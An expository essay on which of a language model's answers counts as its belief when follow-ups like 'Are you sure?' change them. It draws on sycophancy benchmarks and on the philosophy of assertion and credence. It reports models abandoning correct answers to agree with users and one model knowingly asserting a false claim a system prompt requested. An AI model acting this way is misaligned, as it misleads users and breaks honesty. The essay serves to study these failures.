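# Which Answer Counts as a Language Model's Belief When Follow-up Questions Change It

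## What happens when a model is questioned about its own answer

When a user questions a chatbot's answer, the language model behind it often qualifies the answer or replaces it, sometimes for good reason and sometimes after nothing more than "Are you sure?" The two answers then conflict, and it is unclear which one the model believes. This is a problem for researchers who test models for honesty, because they cannot call a statement a lie until they have established what the model believes.

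Here, "first answer" means the model's reply to a question before the user has reacted to it, and "follow-up" means the user's next message about that answer. A hedge is a later answer in which the model commits less firmly to the first answer without replacing it. A reversal replaces the first answer with an incompatible one. Four invented exchanges cover the main cases.

In Transcript A, a user asks which element has atomic number 74, and the model correctly answers tungsten. When the user writes "Are you sure?", the model replies that it thinks the answer is tungsten but could be mistaken, and suggests checking a periodic table.

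In Transcript B, a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "I think it's Sydney." The model apologises for the confusion and answers that the capital is Sydney.

In Transcript C, a user asks whether voting should be compulsory, and the model argues that on balance it should. The user disagrees without giving a reason. The model then calls the question finely balanced and says it leans only slightly towards compulsory voting.

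In Transcript D, a user asks how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 50, counting both ends, and the model answers 40. The user points out that subtraction leaves out one of the ends. For example, 10 to 12 contains three numbers, but 12 minus 10 is 2. The model recounts and correctly answers 41.

The model ends up hedging in A and C and reversing its answer in B and D. Most people would say that it learned something in D and gave in in B, but a chat model produces both replies by the same procedure.

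### How a chat model produces its second answer

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights during training, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The model's input is the whole conversation so far, as one text split into words and pieces of words. The model computes successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, from that text, and uses the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next word. Software then either picks the most probable word or samples one, which means drawing a word at random, weighted by the probabilities. The software adds that word to the text, and the computation repeats until the answer is complete.

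A model draws its first answer, *a*, from P(· | *q*), the probabilities of all possible replies given the question *q*. After a follow-up *f*, it draws its second answer from P(· | *q*, *a*, *f*). The model's weights are the same, but the text it is continuing now includes its first answer and the user's doubt about it. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) describes "Are you sure?" as a prompt that makes the model process its previous answer as new input. If the question is asked in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the earlier exchange, the model draws from P(· | *q*) again.

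Sampling, the follow-up, and the presence of the first answer in the input can therefore each make a second answer differ from the first. To separate these effects, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed stored conversations about 760,000 times to eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay had a matched control that deleted the user's pushback and kept every other byte, including the request to answer again.

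The controls show that a model's first answer makes the same second answer more likely. On 240 short moral stories, where models had to call an action wrong or acceptable, models asked again without pushback changed their verdict far less often than independent draws would have. Some answers still changed, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the rate without pushback reached 26% on the deeper problems in a separate set of arithmetic questions. A plain count of changed answers would have attributed all of those changes to the user's doubt.

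Sampling also means that a model's first answer can differ from the one it usually gives. Huang and Zhang tested this by inserting into the conversation a verdict that the same model had reached in only a minority of its draws. When the user then asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, the rate at which models returned to their usual verdict rose by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models, and the wording of the follow-up made little difference. Such a reversal is mostly the model returning to its usual answer, though it looks like deference in the transcript.

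### Sycophancy and training on human preferences

Developers turn a model trained only to predict text into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Much of this training uses human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and training adjusts the first model's weights towards replies that the second model scores highly. This method made chatbots more helpful and polite, but it also rewards anything else people like in a reply, including agreement.

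Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, credit Perez and colleagues (2022) with first pointing it out in language models. Perez and colleagues found that models repeated users' preferred answers back to them, and suggested preference training as the cause. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined five AI assistants and found all of them sycophantic. According to Saadat and Nemzer, that work showed that both human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. Saadat and Nemzer also offer a plausible explanation for why models apologise when challenged. Raters find a reply that apologises and offers an alternative more polite than one that firmly restates the original answer, so they rate it higher, and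 the model learns from many such ratings to apologise.

Preference training probably doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since Laban and colleagues found it in models trained with and without preference training. In human writing, a question like "Are you sure?" often comes just before a correction, so a model could learn some of the behaviour from text prediction alone.

The word "sycophancy" fits transcript B well but doesn't fit D, because the user in D gave a sound argument. A is harder to classify because the model kept the right answer but expressed less confidence in it after a message that contained no information about tungsten. In C, there may be no correct answer, and whether softening an opinion counts as sycophancy depends on whether the model had an opinion to begin with.

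### How often models change their answers

The first large measurement was the FlipFlop experiment, which Laban and colleagues ran on ten models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro. A simulated user gave the model a classification task with a known answer, from one of seven datasets, and then challenged its reply with one of five fixed messages. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answer 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points between the first and final answers. Every model lost accuracy. The experimenters always took the most probable next word, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

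The share of answers that changed depended heavily on the wording of the follow-up, though none of the messages contained a fact about the question. "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57%. Saying that a teacher had called the answer wrong changed 54%, and claiming to have a doctorate in linguistics changed 47%.

All ten models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which suggests that a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. GPT-4 dropped 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell because about 88% of its answers were right to start with. Dropping a tenth of those lost about 9 percentage points, and dropping 30% of the remaining 12% gained at most 4. Laban and colleagues measured a drop of 6.4 points for GPT-4.

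The FlipFlop figures cover only reversals. When a reply to the challenge neither confirmed nor changed the first answer, as happened often, the simulated user asked for a final answer to the initial question. A hedge like the one in transcript A would have counted as a confirmation or a reversal, depending on that final answer.

The Certainty Robustness Benchmark, which Saadat and Nemzer published in February 2026, applies the same idea to newer models and harder questions. They took 200 mathematics and reasoning problems from LiveBench, a test collection whose makers try to keep its questions out of training data. Each model answered once and then, in separate continuations of the conversation, received "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" or a request to state its confidence from 1 to 100. The table gives the number of right answers out of 200, followed in brackets by the number of right answers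 abandoned and the number of wrong answers corrected.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 abandoned, 7 corrected) | 166 (14 abandoned, 11 corrected) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 abandoned, 6 corrected) | 114 (30 abandoned, 11 corrected) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 abandoned, 10 corrected) | 49 (93 abandoned, 11 corrected) |
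| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6 abandoned, 12 corrected) | 77 (14 abandoned, 18 corrected) |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same accuracy but responded in opposite ways to follow-ups. GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its right answers when the user asked whether it was sure, and 23% when the user flatly contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 7% when asked and 71% when contradicted. Saadat and Nemzer ran no control without a follow-up, so some of these changes may be chance, but chance would affect both follow-ups alike and cannot explain gaps this large. If changing an answer showed how firmly a model believed it, the more forceful message should have changed more answers in both models.

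Saadat and Nemzer's two summary scores are less useful than the raw counts. Their robustness score gives one point for each right answer in either round. This makes it the average of the two accuracies, so a model gets the same score for abandoning a right answer as for correcting a wrong one. Their confidence score adds the stated confidence when the first answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at +69.0, which they interpret as good calibration, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. But a model with the same accuracy that reported 100 for every question would also score +69.0.

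Newer models still change their answers, and which model changes most depends on what the user writes. On the moral stories, Huang and Zhang compared a user who fairly confidently stated the opposite verdict with a user who mildly disputed the answer without naming an alternative. Relative to the control, the opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points in GPT-5-mini and 25.5 in Claude Sonnet 5, while the dispute raised it by 4.7 and 4.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were affected more by the dispute (21.7 and 15.2 points) than by the opinion (13.1 and 2.9). Claude Opus 5 did not move under either. Across ten models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under disputes (−0.01). Huang and Zhang did not treat the stories' human consensus labels as the truth, so their figures measure changes in verdicts, not accuracy.

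Developers' own reports are harder to compare. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang's figures also show Sonnet 5 as less sycophantic when the user disputes the answer, but more sycophantic when the user states an opposing opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, again reports less sycophancy than in earlier models. It is based on about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one AI model probed another and a judge model scored the transcripts for unprompted "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". This definition covers more than giving way on an answer, and the score doesn't measure how often answers flip.

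The same document reports results on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when pushed to by a user or by a system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than other recent Claude models. Anthropic traces the decline to system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning before answering, the model recognised the claim as false, judged the request low in harm and went along with it.

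A model's accuracy on single questions does not predict well how it will respond to being challenged. *Who Flips?* (2026) put counterarguments to seven frontier models and found large differences in how often they abandoned right answers, even among models of similar accuracy. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model gave up right answers about 42% and 43% of the time under pushback, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% and 14% of the time. All these experiments use one challenge per conversation, and accuracy tends to decline further when the user keeps challenging.

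### Four possible verdicts

One view is that the first answer counts as the model's belief. The model gave it before the user had shown any preference, so it reflects little besides what the model learned in training. On this view, the model in transcript B believes that Canberra is the capital, even though it later wrote otherwise. Anyone who holds this view must also account for transcript D, where the model miscounted in its first answer, and for cases where random sampling produces a first answer that the model rarely gives.

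Another view is that the later answer counts. People often speak carelessly at first and mean what they say after reflection, and the later answer draws on everything in the conversation, including any argument the user gave. This view fits D, but anyone who holds it must also accept that a model came to believe the answer was Sydney because a user mentioned it.

A third view is that a model's belief is an internal state, a pattern in the activations that tracks whether the model treats a claim as true, whatever it goes on to write. The behaviour of Mythos 5.1 on MASK gives this view some appeal, although reasoning that a model writes out is still text and not a reading of its activations. Saadat and Nemzer deny that any such state exists. They think a model keeps no inner record of certainty and treats a challenge as one more input. They infer this from how developers train models, and their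 experiment recorded answers and stated confidence but not activations.

The last view is that the model has no single belief. Its weights fix a probability for every reply to every possible text. The question of what the model believes about the capital of Australia may have no answer until a text is specified, just as a country has no single temperature until a place and date are given. A defender of this view still has to explain why some answers, perhaps including tungsten, stay the same under almost any wording while others change as soon as the user expresses doubt.

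## When an assertion and a later hedge contradict each other

We only need to choose between a first answer and a later one if the two conflict, and a flat answer often doesn't conflict with a later hedge. Someone can say that the library closes at six, then admit when asked that they aren't certain, without their confidence having changed. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim a credence, which ranges from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Many second answers that look like a change of mind are compatible with an unchanged credence, but some are not.

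### What each reply commits the speaker to

Asserting a claim means presenting it as true and taking responsibility for backing it up. A speaker who hedges still puts the claim forward but takes less responsibility for it. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) separate hedges that report a weak attitude ("I think", "if I'm not mistaken") from hedges that point to weak evidence ("apparently", "perhaps"). On their account, hedging reduces responsibility because of what it conveys about the speaker's own position. Someone who says "I think" claims less authority than someone who seems to know.

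Hedging words can also be part of the claim. In Benton and van Elswyk's example, a speaker says that Jane probably left the party. If the speaker is answering "Who probably left?", the sentence is a claim about probability, and evidence that Jane was unlikely to leave counts against it. As an answer to "Who left?", it is a weakened claim that Jane left, and it is false only if she stayed.

A speaker who suspends judgement commits neither to a claim nor to its denial. In a retraction, the speaker withdraws an earlier assertion without replacing it. People sometimes retract claims they still believe, for instance when they realise that the listener needs better evidence than the speaker has. In a reversal, the speaker replaces the earlier assertion with an incompatible one and has to defend the new claim instead.

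A hedge one turn after a flat assertion is harder to classify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, listeners normally hear a move from a flat claim to "I think" or "probably" as a retreat to a weaker claim. That would make the later hedge a partial retraction. But speakers can also admit doubt without retreating. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) imagine a woman who says her car is around the corner. When a friend asks whether she is absolutely certain, she says of course not, but that she stands by what she said.

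### One credence, several replies

According to the Lockean thesis, believing a claim means having a credence in it at or above some threshold. Being sure of a claim can be understood the same way, with a higher threshold, and so can being entitled to assert it.

Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.8 that the library closes at six, and that asserting something in casual conversation requires a credence of at least 0.7, while being sure requires at least 0.95. (The example uses a person because it is disputed whether language models have credences.) When a friend asks what time the library closes, Ana can say "Six", because 0.8 is above 0.7. When the friend asks "Are you sure?", she can say "No, I'm not certain", because 0.8 is below 0.95. She has answered two different questions, one about the library and one about her confidence, without changing her mind or her standards.

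The table gives the credence in "six" that each reply requires under the same bars, assuming that "I think" needs a credence above 0.5.

| Reply | Kind | Credence required | Open to Ana at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It closes at six." | Assertion | 0.7 or more | Yes |
| "I think it's six, but I'm not certain." | Hedge | Above 0.5 and below 0.95 | Yes |
| "I can't say whether it's six." | Suspension | Above 0.3 and below 0.7 | No |
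| "I take that back." | Retraction | Below 0.7 | No |
| "It closes at five." | Reversal | 0.3 or less | No |

Credences in incompatible answers can't add up to more than 1, so if Ana's credence in six is 0.8, her credence in five is at most 0.2. To assert five, she would need a credence of at least 0.7 in it, which would leave at most 0.3 for six. Reversing her answer would therefore require her credence in six to fall by at least 0.5. Some replies about her own confidence, such as "It's a coin toss" or "I'm completely certain," are also incompatible with a credence of 0.8.

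A higher bar for asserting would change some of these results. If the friend explains that she left her passport in the library and flies tonight, Ana might raise her bar to 0.9. Ana could then take back her answer or decline to say, even though her credence is still 0.8. But changing the bar would not justify the reversal, because she still thinks six is at least four times as likely as five.

A reversal is weaker evidence of a large change in credence when there are many possible answers. Someone guessing the winner of an election with thirteen candidates might give one candidate a probability of 0.30 and another 0.28, so a tiny shift could change their best guess. The argument also depends on speakers choosing answers based on their credences, but a language model that samples its words can reverse itself by chance.

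### How much confidence an assertion needs

Ana's first reply was proper only if 0.8 is enough for a flat assertion, and many philosophers would say it isn't. Williamson (2000), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, argues that people must assert only what they know. His main argument concerns a lottery. You hold one of a very large number of tickets, and the draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. A friend who knows only the odds tells you flatly that your ticket did not win. You can fairly object that your friend didn't know that, however many tickets there are and however probable that makes the claim.

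Williamson extends the argument to almost any subject. Suppose an expert knows whether some claim is true and runs a lottery with a million tickets. She gives the winner a slip stating the truth and everyone else a slip stating the opposite. If your slip says the claim is false, the chance that it is true is 999,999 in a million, since you almost certainly lost. Williamson thinks you still can't flatly assert it. He concludes that no probability short of 1 is enough by itself to justify an assertion.

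He also appeals to ordinary conversation. People respond to assertions with "How do you know?", which assumes that the speaker knows. And "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds wrong even though it could be true. The knowledge rule explains why, since if the speaker knows it's raining, the second half is false, so the speaker can't know that the whole sentence is true.

On this account, if Ana's only ground for "Six" was evidence that made it 80% likely, she overstated her position, and her hedge corrected that. But Williamson does not require the highest possible certainty for assertion. A speaker can know something and still admit that she isn't certain by Descartes's standards, so saying "I'm not absolutely certain" need not undermine her assertion. If she says "I don't know," however, she concedes that she should not have made the assertion.

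Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something only requires thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. One of their arguments is that it sounds incoherent to say that Claire will probably win but you don't think she will, while it sounds fine to say that she will probably win but you don't know she will. On this view, if Ana's confidence that the library closes at six is 0.8, she believes it and can say "I think it's six", but she shouldn't say "It's six." Clarke replies in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that other everyday expressions for belief fail the tests of weakness that "believe" and "think" are supposed to pass. If Clarke is right, there is an ordinary sense of belief for which 0.8 may be too low.

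Mandelkern and Dorst agree that belief is weak but argue that assertion is equally weak. In one of their cases, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that a guest will bring Indian food and splits the rest among three other cuisines. If someone asks him what the guest will bring, he can simply say, "He'll bring Indian." They also point out that "What do you think?" is a normal way to get someone to make a flat assertion. It is natural to respond to an assertion with "Are you sure?" but odd to respond with "Do you think that?" They infer that an assertion already commits the speaker to believing the claim but leaves open how confident the speaker is.

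A defender of the knowledge rule can say that Liam is predicting or guessing rather than asserting, and that those acts have looser rules. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this saves the rule only if there is a way to tell assertions from guesses without using the rule, and they know of none. To explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that" sounds wrong, they suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, but not before or after it. They admit they can't say why such a norm would exist, but it would explain why doubt sounds wrong inside a flat claim and normal in the next reply.

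This dispute is about when people may assert something, so it has limited bearing on how to work out what a speaker believes. Williamson accepts that people often break his rule, and whichever side is right, people do make unhedged statements when they are only moderately confident. An unhedged first answer is therefore good evidence of which answer the speaker favours, but poor evidence that they are certain of it.

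### Whether a challenge raises the standard

Contextualists about knowledge offer another way to reconcile the two replies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* explains that, on their view, how strong a person's position must be to count as knowing varies with the context in which someone uses the word. In Lewis's (1996) version, from *Elusive knowledge*, a person knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that speakers are properly ignoring. He compares this to calling a surface flat if it has no bumps except those we are properly ignoring.

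Under one of Lewis's rules, which Lihoreau calls Attention, a possibility can't be properly ignored once someone is attending to it. If Ana's friend asks whether the library has changed its hours for the holidays, that possibility now counts. If Ana said earlier that she knew the closing time and now says that she doesn't, both statements may be true. Her credence can stay the same, because she has received no evidence that the hours changed.

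Lewis's rule is about the word "know", but a similar idea applies directly to assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes views on which assertion requires knowledge in some contexts and only justified belief in others. On such a view, a challenge could raise the confidence required for assertion from 0.7 to 0.9, and a speaker whose confidence is 0.8 could then retract without having changed their mind.

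Mandelkern and Dorst accept that standards can rise but deny that merely asking about certainty raises them. In their example, Catherine says she is sure John will bring Indian food. Ezra asks whether she is certain, and she answers that of course she isn't. If his question had raised the standard, her two statements would be consistent, but she seems to have contradicted herself. They think that to raise the standard, Ezra would have to use a stronger word, as in "Are you absolutely sure?", or mention a specific way she could be wrong. A bare "Are you sure?" therefore gives little reason to think the standard has risen. The contextualist explanation works better when the user names a possible mistake, but even then it can justify only a retraction, not a reversal.

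### When the hedge is better evidence

A later hedge can reveal more about a speaker's credence than the assertion did, provided that the credence is the same in both turns, the speaker hedges more readily when less confident, and the first answer left their confidence unstated. Given the bars in the example, Ana's assertion implies a credence between 0.7 and 1, and her later "I'm not certain" lowers the upper limit to 0.95. The friend still needs the assertion, because "I'm not certain" alone doesn't show which answer Ana favours.

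A model may hedge out of habit, whatever its credence, and training that rewards apologetic replies could produce such a habit. Suppose a model is sure of half its answers and unsure of the rest. If it hedges on 90% of the unsure answers and 10% of the sure ones, a hedge raises the probability that the model was unsure from 50% to 90%. If it hedges on 90% of both, the probability stays at 50%, so the hedge carries no information about its credence.

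Some evidence suggests that training can change a model's general manner in this way. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on reactions expressing low self-worth with models trained on ones expressing high self-worth. The low-worth models stated confidence 1 to 2.5 points lower on a nine-point scale, and they changed their answers after pushback more often, by 1 to 23 percentage points depending on the comparison. The training on self-worth included no chemistry or geography, so the models had learned nothing relevant to their answers. But we can't tell from stated confidence alone whether their credences also fell, because a low number may be part of the modest manner.

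A researcher could test whether a model's hedges reflect habit or credence by sending the same follow-up after many first answers and comparing how often the model hedges with how confident it was beforehand, using a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the hedge. A model that hedges purely from habit will hedge as often about the capital of France as about an obscure date, while one whose hedges express its credence will hedge much less on the easy questions. Many models would probably do some of each, hedging at some base rate on every kind of question and more often on hard ones. Only the increase above the base rate would carry information about credence. The result could also depend on how confidence is measured, since Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that four ways of measuring a model's confidence disagreed on the same turns.

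### Transcripts A and C

In transcript A, the answer "tungsten" and the hedge after "Are you sure?" fit a constant credence of 0.8. They also fit a constant credence of 0.99 with a habit of hedging, and a credence that high is quite likely for a fact that appears in every periodic table. Or the question may have lowered the model's credence from 0.99 to 0.8, in which case pressure alone weakened the belief. The transcript doesn't show which of these is true, so it's uncertain how strongly the model believes its answer. But in all three cases the model favours tungsten by a wide margin, and on a Lockean account with a threshold of 0.8 or lower, it believes that the answer is tungsten both before and after the follow-up.

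The two replies in Transcript C are harder to reconcile. After the user disagreed without explanation, the model still leaned slightly towards compulsory voting, so its second reply hedged rather than suspended judgement. A credence of 0.8 doesn't fit that reply, because a slight lean suggests perhaps 0.55. A constant 0.55 fits both replies only if the standard for the first answer was low enough to allow Liam's kind of assertion. That is possible for a contested political question, where someone who asks for a view may expect a best judgement rather than a report of knowledge.

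If so, the second reply describes the model's opinion more accurately than the first. Alternatively, the model may have shifted its answer towards the user's opinion. One way to check is to have another user agree with the first answer, also without giving a reason. If the model then calls the case for compulsory voting strong, its stated lean depends on the user's opinion, and no single credence fits what it tells both users.

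## What it takes for a language model to hold a belief

With Ana, the only question was which replies fitted her credence. A language model may not have a credence, or any other state worth calling a belief. Whether it does depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers have three main accounts. The accounts rarely disagree about people, because someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia normally has the fact stored in memory, acts on it, and does things that others can explain by saying they believe it. A chat model might fit only one of these descriptions.

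### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that stands for a claim and helps cause what the believer does. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out Fodor's version, which requires that the state can be true or false, has effects, and behaves roughly as everyday psychology leads us to expect. They argue that some AI agents already have such states. These agents combine a language model with software that records observations and goals as English sentences in a file, then feeds them back to the model when it plans. A sentence in the file is true or false, and it affects what the agent does next. A plain chat model has no such file, so a representationalist has to look for its beliefs in its activations.

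In transcript A, that means looking for a state that marks tungsten as the element with atomic number 74 and helped produce the first reply. The later hedge doesn't show that this state is gone. Transcript B has at least three possible explanations. The model may still mark Canberra as the capital while a tendency to agree with users produces the word "Sydney". The user's message may have changed what the model marks as true. Or the model may never have had such a state, and wrote "Canberra" only because that word often follows "the capital of Australia is". Reading the transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

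Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. In Stalnaker's version, people believe a claim if they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires in a world where that claim and their other beliefs were true. Nothing in particular has to happen inside them. The model in transcript A probably qualifies as believing its answer, since it would presumably also answer "tungsten" to a reworded question and use the right element in a calculation. It is also disposed to hedge when questioned, but so are many modest people with firm beliefs. In transcript B the tendencies conflict, because the model answers "Canberra" when a user simply asks and "Sydney" once a user has suggested it.

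Schwitzgebel's version of the account allows for such cases. He thinks the full profile of a belief includes tendencies to behave, to think and to have certain conscious experiences, and that someone with only part of the profile is an in-between case. For example, a man might sincerely tell visitors that the bakery has moved but still walk to the old shop every Saturday. Once we have described what he says, thinks and does, there is no further fact about whether he really believes it has moved. The model in transcript B might be in the same position about Canberra. But because Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of the profile, a model without consciousness would be at best an in-between believer about everything, including tungsten. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories require beliefs to involve experience.

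Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Dennett, hold that a system has the beliefs that make the best sense of its behaviour. Dennett says a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a similar, pragmatic definition, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief.

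To interpret behaviour this way, we have to work out beliefs and desires together. Smith and colleagues note that with animals the desires are fairly easy to guess, because most animals want to eat, escape and mate. It is much less clear what a chat model wants, if it wants anything. Transcript A is still fairly easy to interpret, since a modest speaker who believes the answer is tungsten would write just those replies. In transcript B, the model would answer "Sydney" if it believed that the capital is Canberra but wanted to please the user, and it would also answer "Sydney" if it wanted to be accurate and had taken the user's word for it.

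We would expect different answers under the two interpretations if the user then wrote, "I don't mind being wrong, I just need the right answer for a form." The model should go back to Canberra if it had only been trying to please the user, but stay with Sydney if it had come to believe the user. This test still relies on more text from the model. With people, the most convincing evidence of insincerity is an action that contradicts what they say, but as Smith and colleagues point out, a model that only chats has no actions apart from its words.

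### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think researchers should look for belief inside the model, because researchers can inspect and edit its activations but have little behaviour to observe, and a model can't collect winnings from a bet. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from the activations. But a probe can separate true sentences from false ones without detecting a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

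Accuracy means that the representation should mostly mark true claims as true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. This matters because beliefs should help explain why the model does well, and mostly false ones wouldn't. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we have to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

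But other properties, such as being easy to verify online, can coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. An earlier experiment by the same two philosophers shows the problem. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that reached high accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth only in sentences without a "not".

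Coherence requires the representation to obey logic, or the rules of probability if it comes in degrees, and to give the same reading for different wordings of a claim. It must also extend to combinations of subjects, so a method that can read what the model believes about Paris and about Proust should also work on a sentence that mentions both. Without coherence, we couldn't say the model has roughly one view of the world. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, they can check that a model doesn't treat the number of stars in the Milky Way as both odd and even. But a coherent representation may track something other than what the model takes to be true, such as what most Westerners believe or what is true in a novel, since these could also form coherent sets.

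Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because researchers have to develop their probes on questions with known answers, such as the locations of cities, but want to use them on questions where nobody knows the answer or what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence that models fall short, since the pattern separating true from false seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Such a model might track the truth piecemeal, with no single representation of it. Even a uniform representation needn't be a belief, because a signal for "people often say this" could work identically in geography and chemistry.

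To meet the use condition, a model must rely on the representation as a believer would when it answers. Researchers can test this by editing the model's activations. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should start to recommend something else, such as a newspaper. Use alone isn't enough to make a representation a belief, because a model also relies on its representations of grammar and topic. The effect of an edit is also hard to predict without knowing the model's aims, since an honest system and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but use them differently.

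A representation can meet each condition more or less fully. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to treat the representation as a belief. They don't claim that any current model has such a representation.

The conditions also concern a single moment. In the standard Bayesian picture, when a believer learns a fact, their confidence in a claim should become what it previously was on the supposition that the fact was true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model has to meet this or any other requirement on how its beliefs change during a conversation. Suppose a good probe marked "Canberra is the capital" as true before the user's objection in transcript B and as false afterwards. Factuality readings do sometimes flip this way during a conversation. We couldn't tell from the four conditions whether the model had changed its belief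 or whether its state was too unstable to be a belief.

### Whether a model's states aim at truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state is a belief only if truth is the standard by which it succeeds or fails. They draw this from a contrast with imagination. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake if she believes she is, but not if she only imagines it.

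They apply this first to a model trained only to predict text. Its internal states succeed if they help to predict the text. The model might build a picture of the world, perhaps a largely accurate one, because that helps, but a false picture would be more successful if it predicted the text better. So a model of this kind has no beliefs, however much information it contains. If developers then train the model further by rewarding truthful answers, its states must also be true to succeed, and they can then be beliefs.

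On this argument, states that aim at truth must also meet norms of coherence, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues extend the point to degrees of belief, which requires a definition of a model's credence. They use the probabilities of its possible replies to "Is it the case that *p*?" If as(*p*) is the total probability of replies that assent and ds(*p*) the total for replies that dissent, the credence is

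cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

If a model gives a probability of 0.72 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.08 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.20 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Replies such as "I'm quite sure" don't count towards either total because they partly describe the model's own confidence, and Hofweber and colleagues want to be able to test whether that description matches the credence.

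An argument from Joyce (1998) shows why such credences ought to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Whichever of the two is true, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The incoherent credences are therefore further from the truth either way, which is a defect in anything meant to be accurate.

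It is harder to say what training has made the model's states aim at. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward answers they believe are true, and those beliefs are sometimes wrong. Raters also reward agreement, so training may have selected the state that produced "Sydney" in transcript B for agreeing with the user. The definition of credence doesn't resolve this, because it takes the bare question as input. The same formula could give a very different number if the user's remark about Sydney came before the question. Hofweber and colleagues say the formula measures "revealed belief", and they warn that it fails for any model that can lie.

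### The objection from next-word prediction

A sceptic can object that saying the model believed something adds nothing to the explanation of transcript B, because the weights and the preceding text already determine the probability of every next word. Sceptics often cite Shanahan's remark that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this argument confuses what a system does with how it does it. A model might predict text well partly by keeping track of what is true. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, but people track the truth in many areas because it helps them reproduce. The comparison also raises a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues. If the process that shaped a state sets the standard for its success, it isn't obvious why human beliefs should aim at truth rather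 than reproduction.

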